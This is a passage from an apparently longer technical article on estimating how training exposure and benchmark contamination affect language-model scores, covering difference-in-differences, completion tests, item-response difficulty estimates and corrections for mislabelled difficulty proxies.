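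Researchers need the group with no exposure to measure how often the model guesses correctly. In another version of the experiment, Gaber and colleagues used people with common first and last names, and accuracy was 60% with no exposure and levelled off around 87%. The 87% overstates how much the model learned because it includes correct guesses. If the model guesses equally well on all the facts it hasn't learned, the share learned is (0.87 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 68%. The same calculation gives 94% for the facts with invented names.

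One training run can test many facts and frequencies, but testing another model or method requires another run. Gaber and colleagues needed 24 GPU hours to train a 360-million-parameter model and 12,000 to 15,000 to train a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) saved compute by running ten unrelated experiments at once while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training text, and in a separate test they found negligible interaction between the experiments.

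In one of the ten, a program checked how well the model was learning a set of invented facts every 1,000 steps and adjusted their frequency to keep progress on target. At the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about these facts. This method can find a high enough frequency, but it makes frequency depend on difficulty again. If the program adjusted each fact's frequency separately, the hardest facts would appear most often, and frequent facts could look harder to learn than rare ones.

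### From invented facts to real ones

These experiments show that repetition improves recall of invented facts. Their numbers are harder to apply to real facts, partly because a fact can appear 1,000 times under many different training conditions. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies generally had a weaker effect in a training set of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that when the biographies made up a small enough share of the mix, longer training barely helped, even though each biography appeared more often.

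A fact's share of the training text may therefore matter more than its number of copies. In the smaller Hubble training set, 16 copies amount to one per 6.25 billion tokens. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, so if only the share mattered, a threshold of 16 copies in the Hubble experiment would correspond to 2,400 for Llama 3. Nobody has tested this at that scale.

Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them, but inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. This is a reason for caution about experiments that add facts to an already trained model. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which teaches existing models about 50 pairs of invented people at different frequencies, notes that this procedure doesn't reconstruct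 the original training.

Real facts also appear in more varied forms than most inserted ones. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that models learned invented facts less well from structured lists than from varied documents. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among frequent real facts, the ones the model got right appeared more often in passages that explicitly named both the subject and the answer. They treat this as a correlation and suggest testing whether it is causal by replacing indirect mentions with names.

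Another difference is that models often know related facts about real subjects. In the experiment with common names, interference from real people may be one reason accuracy levelled off at 87%, though Gaber and colleagues also suspect the quality of the generated facts. Wei and colleagues tested the role of fame more directly by inserting passages from popular and unpopular books, each copied a random number of times. They expected the model to memorize popular books better because other texts discuss them. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight advantage for popular books in the larger one. This suggests that fame has little effect on memorization once the number of copies is fixed, at least for exact text.

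There is also direct evidence that adding text about real facts helps. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), adding web pages to the training text raised factual scores. These pages were selected for their usefulness in answering benchmark questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary additional mention would help.

Wei and colleagues came closest to combining real facts with random frequencies. They inserted passages from Wikipedia articles about events that happened after the other training text was collected. With four copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the passages measurably better than passages it hadn't seen, but it needed 16 copies to be measurably better at reproducing them word for word. Asking questions about those events would test whether the model had also learned the facts.

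## Whether the model saw the old questions or the old questions were easier

An experimenter who inserts invented facts controls what goes into the model's training data, but people who test a finished model usually know only its training cutoff, the date when the developer stopped collecting training text. Questions published before the cutoff may be in the training data and later ones should not be, so a higher score on the older questions looks like memorization. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) cites an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest older questions on the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

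Difficulty alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. But most gaps in later studies are much smaller, and newer questions could easily be hard enough to produce them. A question's publication date can affect both whether the model saw it and how hard it is, which opens a back-door path from exposure to the score.

### Contamination

Roberts and colleagues define contamination as exposure during training to examples similar or identical to those in the test. Memorization is narrower and means that the model can reproduce such examples exactly or almost exactly. A model can be contaminated without having memorized anything, and contamination may not raise its score.

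*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct contamination, in which the training text includes the questions and answers, from derivative contamination, in which it includes only the source material. Paraphrased and translated questions count as direct contamination. Whether derivative contamination is a problem depends on whether the claim is about knowledge or reasoning. A model that recalls Dante's birthplace from its training text knows that fact, but a model that read the proof behind a mathematics question may not have reasoned its way to the answer.

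For a model that was exposed to the old questions only, the gap between old and new is the sum of two parts:

gap = (old score with exposure − old score without exposure) + (old score without exposure − new score)

The first bracket is the effect of exposure, and the second is the change in difficulty. Both contain the score the model would have had on the old questions without exposure, which nobody can observe for a model that was exposed. Adjusting for publication date doesn't help, because no new question was exposed, which violates positivity. Comparing only old questions could also be biased. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data, since hard ones written by specialists circulate less. Exposed questions would then be easier, on average, than unexposed ones of the same age.

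### Subtracting the change in difficulty

A second model that was exposed to neither set can supply the missing number. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

| | Old questions | New questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Unexposed model | 65% | 57% | 8 points |

The unexposed model never saw the old questions, so its 8-point gap estimates how much easier they were. Without exposure, the other model would have scored 60 + 8 = 68% on the old questions. It scored 80%, so the estimated effect of exposure is the remaining 12 points.

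The calculation assumes that the change in difficulty would have lowered both models' scores by the same amount, which is known as the parallel trends assumption. The models don't have to be equally good. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that the method allows for confounders only if they add a constant amount to the average outcome. The assumption fails if, for example, the new questions include more geometry and the exposed model is unusually bad at geometry.

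The comparison model also must not have seen the old questions. If 5 points of its old score came from exposure, the change in difficulty would be 3 points, and the effect of exposure on the first model would be 17 points instead of 12.

### Percentage points or log-odds

An equal change in percentage points isn't an equal change on other scales. Many statistical models of test scores use log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Repeating the calculation in log-odds gives

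exposed model: 1.386 − 0.405 = 0.981

unexposed model: 0.619 − 0.282 = 0.337

effect of exposure: 0.981 − 0.337 = 0.644

On this scale, the exposed model's expected score on the old questions without exposure is 0.405 + 0.337 = 0.742, or 67.8%. The effect is then 12.2 points, almost the same as before, because the two models score similarly on the new questions.

Suppose the only unexposed model is a weak one scoring 12% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. Its gap is still 8 points, so the calculation in percentage points still gives an exposure effect of 12 points. In log-odds, however, its gap is 1.186, which makes the exposed model's expected score on the old questions 83%. It scored 80%, so on this scale exposure appears to have lowered its score by 3 points, and we can't tell from the data which scale is right.

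*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that, unless the treatment is as good as randomly assigned, parallel trends hold on every scale only under restrictive conditions. The practical remedy is to use a comparison model with about the same score on the new questions. If the two scores are identical, the predicted score on the old questions is the comparison model's score on them, whatever the scale. But the models most certain not to have seen the old questions are old ones, which are usually much weaker.

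### Questions that people copied often

Roberts and colleagues had no unexposed model, so they compared questions that were often copied with ones that were rarely copied. They collected Codeforces questions from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often each one's name or number appeared on GitHub. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo both had a training cutoff of September 2021. If questions are popular because they are easy, popularity should predict success on questions from both before and after the cutoff. If popularity matters because it increases exposure, it should predict success only on questions from before the cutoff.

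The regression was

share of test cases passed ~ (difficulty + GitHub presence) × published after the cutoff

where difficulty is the site's own rating and the multiplication lets both associations change at the cutoff. An earlier version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), reports the results as odds ratios, the factor by which the odds of passing a test case change when the variable rises by one unit:

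| | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after | GPT-3.5-Turbo, before | GPT-3.5-Turbo, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub presence (log) | 1.045 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.014 |
| Difficulty | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.115 | 0.228 |
| Questions | 6,738 | 1,378 | 6,738 | 1,378 |

For GPT-4, the association with GitHub presence disappeared after the cutoff, and the confidence intervals for the two periods don't overlap. The evidence is weaker for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose intervals overlap. Neither model solved any of the newer puzzles on Project Euler, a site with difficult mathematical puzzles, so those results can't show whether popularity still mattered.

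The effect on Codeforces is small. If the logarithm is natural, the model's odds of solving a question are about 11% higher when the question has ten times as many mentions, enough to raise a pass rate from 50% to 52.5%. But this compares more exposure with less. Even a rarely copied question may have been in the training data, so the effect of seeing a question at all, compared with never seeing it, could be much larger.

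The result may be less certain than it looks. Some Codeforces questions have over 500 test cases, and a program that passes one will often pass the rest. An ordinary binomial regression treats the test cases as independent trials, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Popularity may also not be comparable between old and new questions, because new ones had less time to accumulate copies before the researchers counted the copies in 2023.

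Roberts and colleagues checked whether the questions had changed. The mix of topics and difficulty ratings did not shift significantly at the cutoff. But the typical input in the public test cases grew from 18 to 38 characters, so the questions did change in a way that the ratings may not capture. They accept that a hidden confounder could influence both exposure and performance. They also tested memory directly by asking the models for a question's title given its number, and found that a question's presence on GitHub made no difference.

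### Writing new questions of the same difficulty

Another approach is to write new questions that are as difficult as the old ones, so that the second part of the gap is zero. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their replacement, GSM1k, has 1,205 questions written by people without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K questions as examples and had to match the number of steps in the solution. Reviewers discarded questions with disputed answers, and the researchers then dropped others until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K.

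They tested the match in three ways:

- **Telling them apart.** People who saw four GSM8K questions and one from GSM1k picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- **Human speed.** In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- **Unexposed models.** GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, had similar scores on both sets.

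These checks are weaker than they look. The standard deviations of the human scores were 0.93 and 1.11. If these measure the variation between people and we treat the two averages as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about 0.5 fewer to 1.0 more questions solved on GSM1k. So the new questions could be about a tenth harder for people. The two unexposed models were also poor at mathematics, so their scores had little room to fall.

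The models' results are better evidence that the two sets match in difficulty. The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size. But other models, including some at every level of accuracy, showed little or no drop, and the Claude models did slightly better on the new questions. This comparison is an informal difference-in-differences, because if GSM1k were much harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should all have done worse on it. For a model with 70% accuracy, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which makes an 8-point drop convincing but not a 2-point drop.

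A drop doesn't show that the model memorized the questions. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, and its rank correlation with the model's drop was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose public training data include a few GSM8K questions, showed almost no drop. Developers can also raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. The drop measures the combined effect of memorization and these practices. Even the affected models could do much of the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new questions.

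If a replacement set doesn't quite match the original, reference models can correct for the difference. *ConStat* (2024) made the original questions slightly easier and found that comparing average scores then indicated contamination where there was none. Its method uses reference models to estimate how scores on the two sets relate, and it allows that relationship to be curved. This avoids choosing between percentage points and log-odds, but it still requires reference models that haven't seen the original questions.

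### The same text before and after training

In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorization as how much better a model predicts a text because it trained on that text. They estimate this causal effect from the order of training. Developers usually shuffle the training text and feed it to the model in batches, saving copies of the model at intervals. If the model reaches a batch at step 50,000, only the copies saved after that step have trained on it.

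For each batch, the estimate is

memorization = (change in the batch's log-likelihood) − (change in the log-likelihood of held-out text)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text. Suppose a batch's average log-likelihood rises from −5,020 to −4,990 when the model trains on it, while the average for text the model never trains on rises from −5,000 to −4,990. Of the batch's rise of 30, 10 is general improvement and 20 is memorization.

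The estimate requires parallel trends and that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are much more plausible here than in a comparison of old and new benchmark questions. Shuffling assigns texts to training steps at random, so early and late batches are equally difficult on average. The held-out text may differ somewhat, for example if the developers removed duplicates only from the training text, but a constant difference cancels out.

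Lesci and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data. They tracked about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones across 96 saved versions of each model. Larger models memorized more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through the data, the most recent batches had the strongest effect and the effect of many earlier ones was no longer statistically significant, so a text's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model remembers.

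The method needs saved versions of the model and a known training order, which few developers publish. It gives averages for groups of texts, so it can't show whether the model memorized a particular question. It also measures how well the model predicts text, and a model may predict a question's wording better without answering the question correctly more often.

When experiments deliberately expose a model to a benchmark, they measure correct answers directly. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorize. At the lowest setting, the model answered 55.8% of Turkish commonsense questions correctly when they were in the training data and 55.6% when they were not. At the highest reported setting, the figures were 63.4% and 56.4%. The gains were therefore 7.6 and 0.8 points, a difference-in-differences of 6.8 points.

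*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a larger effect. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.3% on six benchmarks when its training data included three copies of each, and 42.5% when it was trained on a similar amount of clean data. Both versions answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the difference. The effect varied widely across benchmarks, with accuracy rising from 21.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2025 but staying at 77.5% on the AMC 2023 competition.

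### Completing a question from its opening

If the training data are secret, a researcher can show a model the beginning of a question and see whether it writes the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. From this partial text, the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%.

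Lesci and colleagues point out that such tests assume a model that hasn't seen a text would never complete it. That is reasonable for long, complicated passages, but short or formulaic ones may be easy to predict. Wu and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and newer questions, which lets us check this assumption. The table shows how often each model completed the text exactly.

| | MATH-500, 60% shown | LiveMathBench (May 2025), 60% shown | AIME 2024, 80% shown | AIME 2025, 80% shown |
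|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |

AIME 2025 took place after both models were released, yet one model completed five of its 30 questions and the other completed three, so the assumption fails when most of the text is given. The difference-in-differences is still 50.8 points for the first pair of benchmarks and 36.7 for the second. Predictability could explain this only if the old texts were far easier than the new ones for Qwen to guess but hardly easier for Llama, which is implausible. The result is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included the older questions.

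This evidence doesn't show how much exposure raised Qwen's score on complete questions, since the model might have solved many of them anyway. It does affect other research. Several studies had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose after training with random rewards, which carry no information about mathematics. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic expressions, where only correct rewards produced steady gains. They conclude that random rewards had merely helped the model retrieve memorized answers. That may be right, but exposure wasn't the only difference, because the arithmetic questions were also a different kind of task and were scored with partial credit for close answers.

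*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also finds that Qwen2.5 can complete old mathematics questions. It reports that Qwen3 models did well in a similar test on MATH-500 and AMC 2023 but far worse on AIME 2025, and treats this as consistent with contamination. The drop is equally consistent with a difference in difficulty, because AIME is a harder competition for students who have done well on the AMC.

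Automated detection methods have the same weakness. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested several on models with known training data and found that none reliably identified which part of a benchmark the model had trained on. One flagged differences between the parts as exposure.

### When there is no drop after the cutoff

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that a drop in scores after the cutoff can appear or disappear depending on how researchers write the questions. They had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions based on mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models did slightly better on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 points on average. The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked three of the models to fill in the blanks. On this task,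 all three did worse after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

Drops that small could be due to chance, since 400 papers with five blanks each give a standard error of about 2 points. Three models showed larger drops, of 3.5 to 5.3 points, on an earlier set of papers. The pattern also held for programming questions from LiveCodeBench, where the drop largely disappeared after a language model reworded the questions without changing their solutions.

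Zhang, Dev and colleagues emphasize that a model may be contaminated even if its scores don't drop on newer questions. They suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier. If exposure added 3 points to the old scores and the new questions were 5 points easier, the models would score 2 points higher on the new questions, close to what the researchers observed. Rewording the questions could also remove a real advantage from exposure, because a model can use a paper's remembered phrasing to fill in a blank but perhaps not to work through a multi-step derivation.

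Small sets of new questions make the comparison even harder. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) splits 1,000 data science questions at June 2024. GPT-5.4 solved 67.6% of the older questions and 60.4% of the newer ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 59.3% and 63.5%. The difference-in-differences is 11.4 points, nearly as large as in the invented example. But only 96 of the questions are newer, so the standard error of that estimate is about 7 points if the models' errors are independent. Both models came out in 2026 and were probably trained on text from after June 2024, so they may have seen the newer questions too. *DSEffi-Bench* presents the split only as a sensitivity check.

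*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports larger gaps on forecasting questions, with models 5 to 26 points more accurate when the outcome was known before their cutoff. Exposure here means having read the outcome, which plainly helps, but the raw gaps also include any difference in how predictable the events were. Ranking the models on only the 94 questions that were uncontaminated for all of them moved Claude Opus from second place to ninth. Some of the change in ranking is probably noise, since a ranking based on 94 questions is unstable even without contamination.

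### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides evidence of exposure that doesn't depend on dates. The researchers gave four base models, which haven't been trained as assistants, some solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test that weren't in the prompt. Over many runs, it reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K with the answers, compared with 0.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE also repeated a spelling mistake from one programming question. A model that hadn't seen the questions would almost never reproduce them this way, however easy they were.

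To correct the scores, the researchers count every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four models. This correction penalizes exposure but doesn't estimate how much exposure raised the score, because it assumes the model couldn't have solved any of those questions without having seen them.

The GSM8K figures show how strict that assumption is. ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%, but the 17.2% comes entirely from the 19.9% of questions that it didn't recite. It therefore solved about 86% of those, compared with about 92% of the ones it recited. That 6-point difference isn't a reliable estimate either, because the model may also have trained on questions it didn't recite, and easier questions may be easier to recite.

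The same researchers looked for contamination in models that work as agents. On 89 programming tasks with slightly altered requirements, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13.3 points lower than on the originals and Kimi-K3.1-Pro 15.8 points lower. The altered tasks may be harder, and without a model that hadn't seen the originals, we can't tell how much of each drop comes from difficulty.

A comparison of two Kimi models on the same tasks is more informative. On nine of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests, while its predecessor did so on one. In another test, the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody. It gave the exact ranges that the hidden test checks for all four voices, although the instructions mentioned none. Voice ranges are standard material in music textbooks, so a more capable model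 might guess some of these rules. Changing the hidden rules to unconventional ones would separate guessing from prior exposure, because a model that had seen the original tests would keep following the old rules. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that an earlier audit made a similar change by editing a task's instructions to contradict a remembered rule, and Kimi K3.1 continued to apply the rule.

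## What must be assumed when difficulty cannot be observed

Feng and colleagues compared answers to the same question, and the *Hubble* experiment randomized how often each text appeared in training, so neither study required a measure of question difficulty. An analyst with only a usage log has neither advantage and needs a proxy, a measured stand-in for difficulty. The analyst then has to assume that adjusting for the proxy removes enough of the bias. The usual proxies are human grades, human solve rates, the failure rates of other models, ratings by language models, and estimates from item response theory.

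### Estimating difficulty from a table of answers

The simplest item response model is the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table of answers. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves it unchanged. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, prove that in a more flexible version of the model the answers determine the order of the difficulties but not their exact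 values. The order is enough to sort questions into difficulty bands and adjust for the band.

In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer item response theory to raw failure rates because a strong model's failure is better evidence that a question is hard than a weak model's. Suppose strong models fail half their attempts at one question and weak models fail half their attempts at another. The failure rates are equal, but item response theory's Rasch model correctly rates the first question as harder. This advantage depends on different models attempting different questions. If every model attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as their failure rates do.

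### Where the measures disagree

Human grades of difficulty are easy to record but depend on someone's judgment. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, consider grade-level labels largely subjective, partly because education systems differ. They measured the difficulty of 607 new mathematics questions as the share of attempts that five models failed. Models tended to fail more often on longer questions and on those with longer solutions, but the rank correlations were only 0.28 and 0.32, so length is a poor substitute for difficulty. Any question that did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking fail had also been rejected or revised. This selection narrows the range of difficulty, which may weaken the correlations, and makes the test harder for models that resemble those two.

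Qu and colleagues used the answers of 140 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in MATH-500, which people had graded for difficulty from 1 to 5. The median estimate generally rose with the grade. Level 1 geometry and level 3 intermediate algebra were exceptions, but this may be due to chance, since dividing the questions by five grades and seven subjects leaves an average of only 14 per group. Difficulty also varied within each grade, especially the higher ones. This is a more serious problem for adjustment, because many individual questions could have misleading grades even if the medians rose steadily.

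Correlations across individual questions are less encouraging. *RIDE* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of mathematics questions and models' average accuracy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compares difficulty estimates from item response theory with several human measures, including expert ratings. It finds little or no positive correlation on most datasets and some negative correlations on MMLU-Pro.

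*RankLLM* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement, at 90%, but with human judgments of difficulty rather than the labels used in the other study. Its method resembles a failure rate in which failures by strong models count for more. The results depended heavily on the choice of models. With only models of more than 50 billion parameters, 58% of the questions came out as overly easy. With only small or only medium-sized models, more than 30% came out as impossible. Questions within either group can't be told apart by difficulty, so a pool of similar models gives a coarse measure even if it includes many models.

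A language model can also rate questions directly. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam, whose difficulty can be measured from real students' answers. Even with each model's best prompt, the rank correlations between its ratings and the measured difficulty were only 0.10 to 0.37. Every model also underestimated difficulty, but that wouldn't affect an adjustment, because subtracting the same amount from every rating doesn't change their order. The poor ordering would affect it, though part of the problem may come from the test itself, since the models saw English translations and text descriptions of the exam's diagrams. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) also finds that models agree with one another about difficulty more than they agree with students' results, and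 that larger models are not reliably better.

### What a poor proxy costs

In the 1,000-question example where the model used the concept mostly on easy questions, adjusting for true difficulty reduced the raw gap of 36 points to the true effect of 7.5 points. Now suppose the analyst has only a difficulty label that is wrong for a random 20% of the easy questions and a random 20% of the hard ones.

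| | Labelled easy | Labelled hard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the concept | 320 easy + 20 hard = 340 | 80 easy + 80 hard = 160 |
| Correct | 304 + 10 = 314 (92.4%) | 76 + 40 = 116 (72.5%) |
| Questions without it | 80 easy + 80 hard = 160 | 20 easy + 320 hard = 340 |
| Correct | 72 + 32 = 104 (65.0%) | 18 + 128 = 146 (42.9%) |
| Gap | +27.4 points | +29.6 points |

Each label covers 500 questions, so the adjusted effect is 0.5 × 27.4 + 0.5 × 29.6 = 28.5 points. A label that is right 80% of the time removes only about a quarter of the bias. As the first column shows, this is because 94% of the questions labelled easy that have the concept really are easy, compared with 50% of those without it. Even a label that is wrong 5% of the time would leave an estimate of 15.1 points, twice the true effect. In the reverse case, where the model uses the concept mostly on hard questions, the label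 that is wrong 20% of the time changes the estimate from −21 to −13.5 points, so a helpful concept still looks harmful.

Real proxies may well be worse than this label. Its correlation with true difficulty is 0.6, whereas the best language model in Brant and colleagues' test reached a correlation of 0.37 with difficulty for students. A two-way label with a correlation of 0.37 would be wrong about 31% of the time, and the adjusted gap would be 33 points.

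The direction of the error in the example is known. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016), by Miao and colleagues, cites a result from Greenland that adjusting for a two-valued proxy generally reduces confounding bias, provided that the proxy's errors are unrelated to treatment and outcome among questions of the same true difficulty. If difficulty has more than two levels, the result also requires conditions such as accuracy falling steadily as difficulty increases, and use of the treatment either steadily rising or steadily falling. The second condition could easily fail, because a model may use a concept mainly on questions of medium difficulty. Easy questions may not require the concept, and the model may fail to retrieve it on hard ones.

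Adjusting for a poor measure of difficulty can still remove all confounding by difficulty if that measure determined which questions got the treatment. Suppose an experimenter uses the same faulty labels as before and gives a hint to a random 80% of the questions labelled easy and a random 20% of those labelled hard. If the hint has the same effects as the concept, the gap between questions with and without the hint is 6 points among those labelled easy and 9 points among those labelled hard, and the average is exactly 7.5. Adjusting for the label blocks the back-door path because true difficulty can influence the treatment only through the label, so knowing the rule that assigned the treatment is more useful than having a better measure of difficulty.

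### Difficulty estimates that already contain the treatment

A difficulty label must not depend on the treatment, and this rules out scores calculated from treated answers, even with item response theory. In the Rasch model, a hint with effect τ changes the log-odds of a correct answer to

θ − b + τ

If the hinted questions appear in the records only with the hint, the answers determine b − τ, the difficulty minus the hint's effect, but not b or τ separately. Adding 0.5 to both τ and the difficulty of every hinted question would leave the model's fit to the records unchanged.

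An analyst who leaves out τ, the hint's effect, will conclude that the hinted questions were easier, and adjusting for the resulting difficulty score will hide some or all of that effect. Excluding the tested model's own answers from the score doesn't help if the other models saw the hints too. The score has to come from answers given without hints.

When the treatment is exposure to a question during training, answers from unexposed models may be hard to find. If many developers trained their models on the same public benchmark, its questions will have low failure rates and will look easy. Adjusting for those failure rates would remove part of the exposure effect that the analyst wanted to measure.

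### One difficulty scale for every model

The Rasch model assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every language model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* offers some support for this as an approximation, since the accuracy of Qwen3 models fell steadily as difficulty rose, even though difficulty was estimated from other models. But *RIDE* found that difficulty estimates based on 11 Qwen models alone correlated poorly with both human ratings and the accuracy of a wider group of models.

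Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested the assumption on a larger scale. They estimated the difficulty of MMLU's 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 models. When they split the models into two random groups of 500 and estimated difficulty separately, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. The estimates therefore contain little random error, but this test doesn't show whether they would hold for a new family of models, because the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of family and size, and many of these will have been in both groups.

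Paquin and Jain then asked whether features of the wording predict difficulty in the same way across subjects. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), questions with a higher share of names were harder, but other subjects showed no such relationship. They also estimated separate abilities for STEM and other subjects. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, but using both predicted held-out answers better than using a single ability.

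They conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts and not reasoning, which goes further than their evidence. Dividing questions by subject separates the two only crudely, since college biology, for example, counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall. They also report that 11 of the 50 best models on the whole test fall outside the top 50 on STEM questions. But about as many fell outside the top 50 on randomly chosen groups of subjects, so this isn't evidence of a difference specific to STEM.

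Another of Paquin and Jain's results shows how easily the scale can create an apparent difference between models. The accuracy of stronger models on STEM questions seemed to fall more steeply as questions required more reasoning steps, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But answers simulated without any such difference gave an even stronger correlation, −0.90. On a four-option test, weak models can't fall much below 25%, so their accuracy has less room to drop. When Paquin and Jain included guessing in their statistical model, a small difference remained, at most about 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation of reasoning depth for each unit of ability.

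The audit is also relevant to usage logs, where analysts often adjust for the text of a query in the hope that it captures difficulty. A sentence encoder, which turns text into numbers, explained only about 13% of the variance in MMLU difficulty from the full text of the questions and answer options. Better encoders might explain more, but adjusting for text in this way could leave most differences in difficulty unaccounted for.

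Difficulty that is specific to one model biases a comparison only if it influences the treatment. If a router has no information about how a model will do on a query, that model's particular weaknesses can affect the routing only through clues in the query. If the model itself determines when to use a concept, its weaknesses might well influence the treatment. In that case, the failure rates of other models capture only the difficulty the models share, and adding more models won't capture the rest.

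### Correcting for a known error rate

If the analyst knows how often a label is wrong, it is possible to undo the damage. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, describes how to recover a causal effect from the probability of each label at each true level of difficulty. In the table, there are 314 correct answers with the concept among questions labelled easy and 116 among those labelled hard. If E and H are the numbers of correct answers to questions that are truly easy and truly hard, then

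0.8E + 0.2H = 314

0.2E + 0.8H = 116

The solution is E = 380 and H = 50, the true counts. Solving for the other counts in the same way recovers the original table and the 7.5-point effect.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed error rate. That rate is usually uncertain, so it makes sense to run a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of values. Elazar and colleagues left this to future work in their study of training text. Frauen and colleagues recommend it when the usual assumptions are in doubt.

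| Assumed error rate of the label | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | +28.5 points |
| 10% | +23.1 points |
| 15% | +17.8 points |
| 20% | +7.5 points |
| 22% | +0.3 points |

The estimated effect changes fastest when the assumed error rate is near the true rate of 20%. Assuming 15% makes the estimate more than twice the true effect, and assuming about 22% reduces it to zero.

The records rule out some error rates. An error rate of 25% would imply that the model correctly answered 83 of 70 easy questions without the concept. The highest rate that avoids such impossible results is 22.4%, which gives an effect of −1.5 points. If all the analyst knows about the label is that its errors are random and equally common for easy and hard questions, the effect could be anywhere from −1.5 to +28.5 points. This is partial identification, in which the data and assumptions limit the effect to a range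 without fixing its value. A real analysis would also have to widen the range to allow for sampling error.

### Using two proxies

A second proxy can take the place of a known error rate. Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that two proxies with independent errors can be enough to identify the effect. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) describes their estimator for the case where all relationships are linear. If V and W are two difficulty labels, with 1 for hard and 0 for easy, it is

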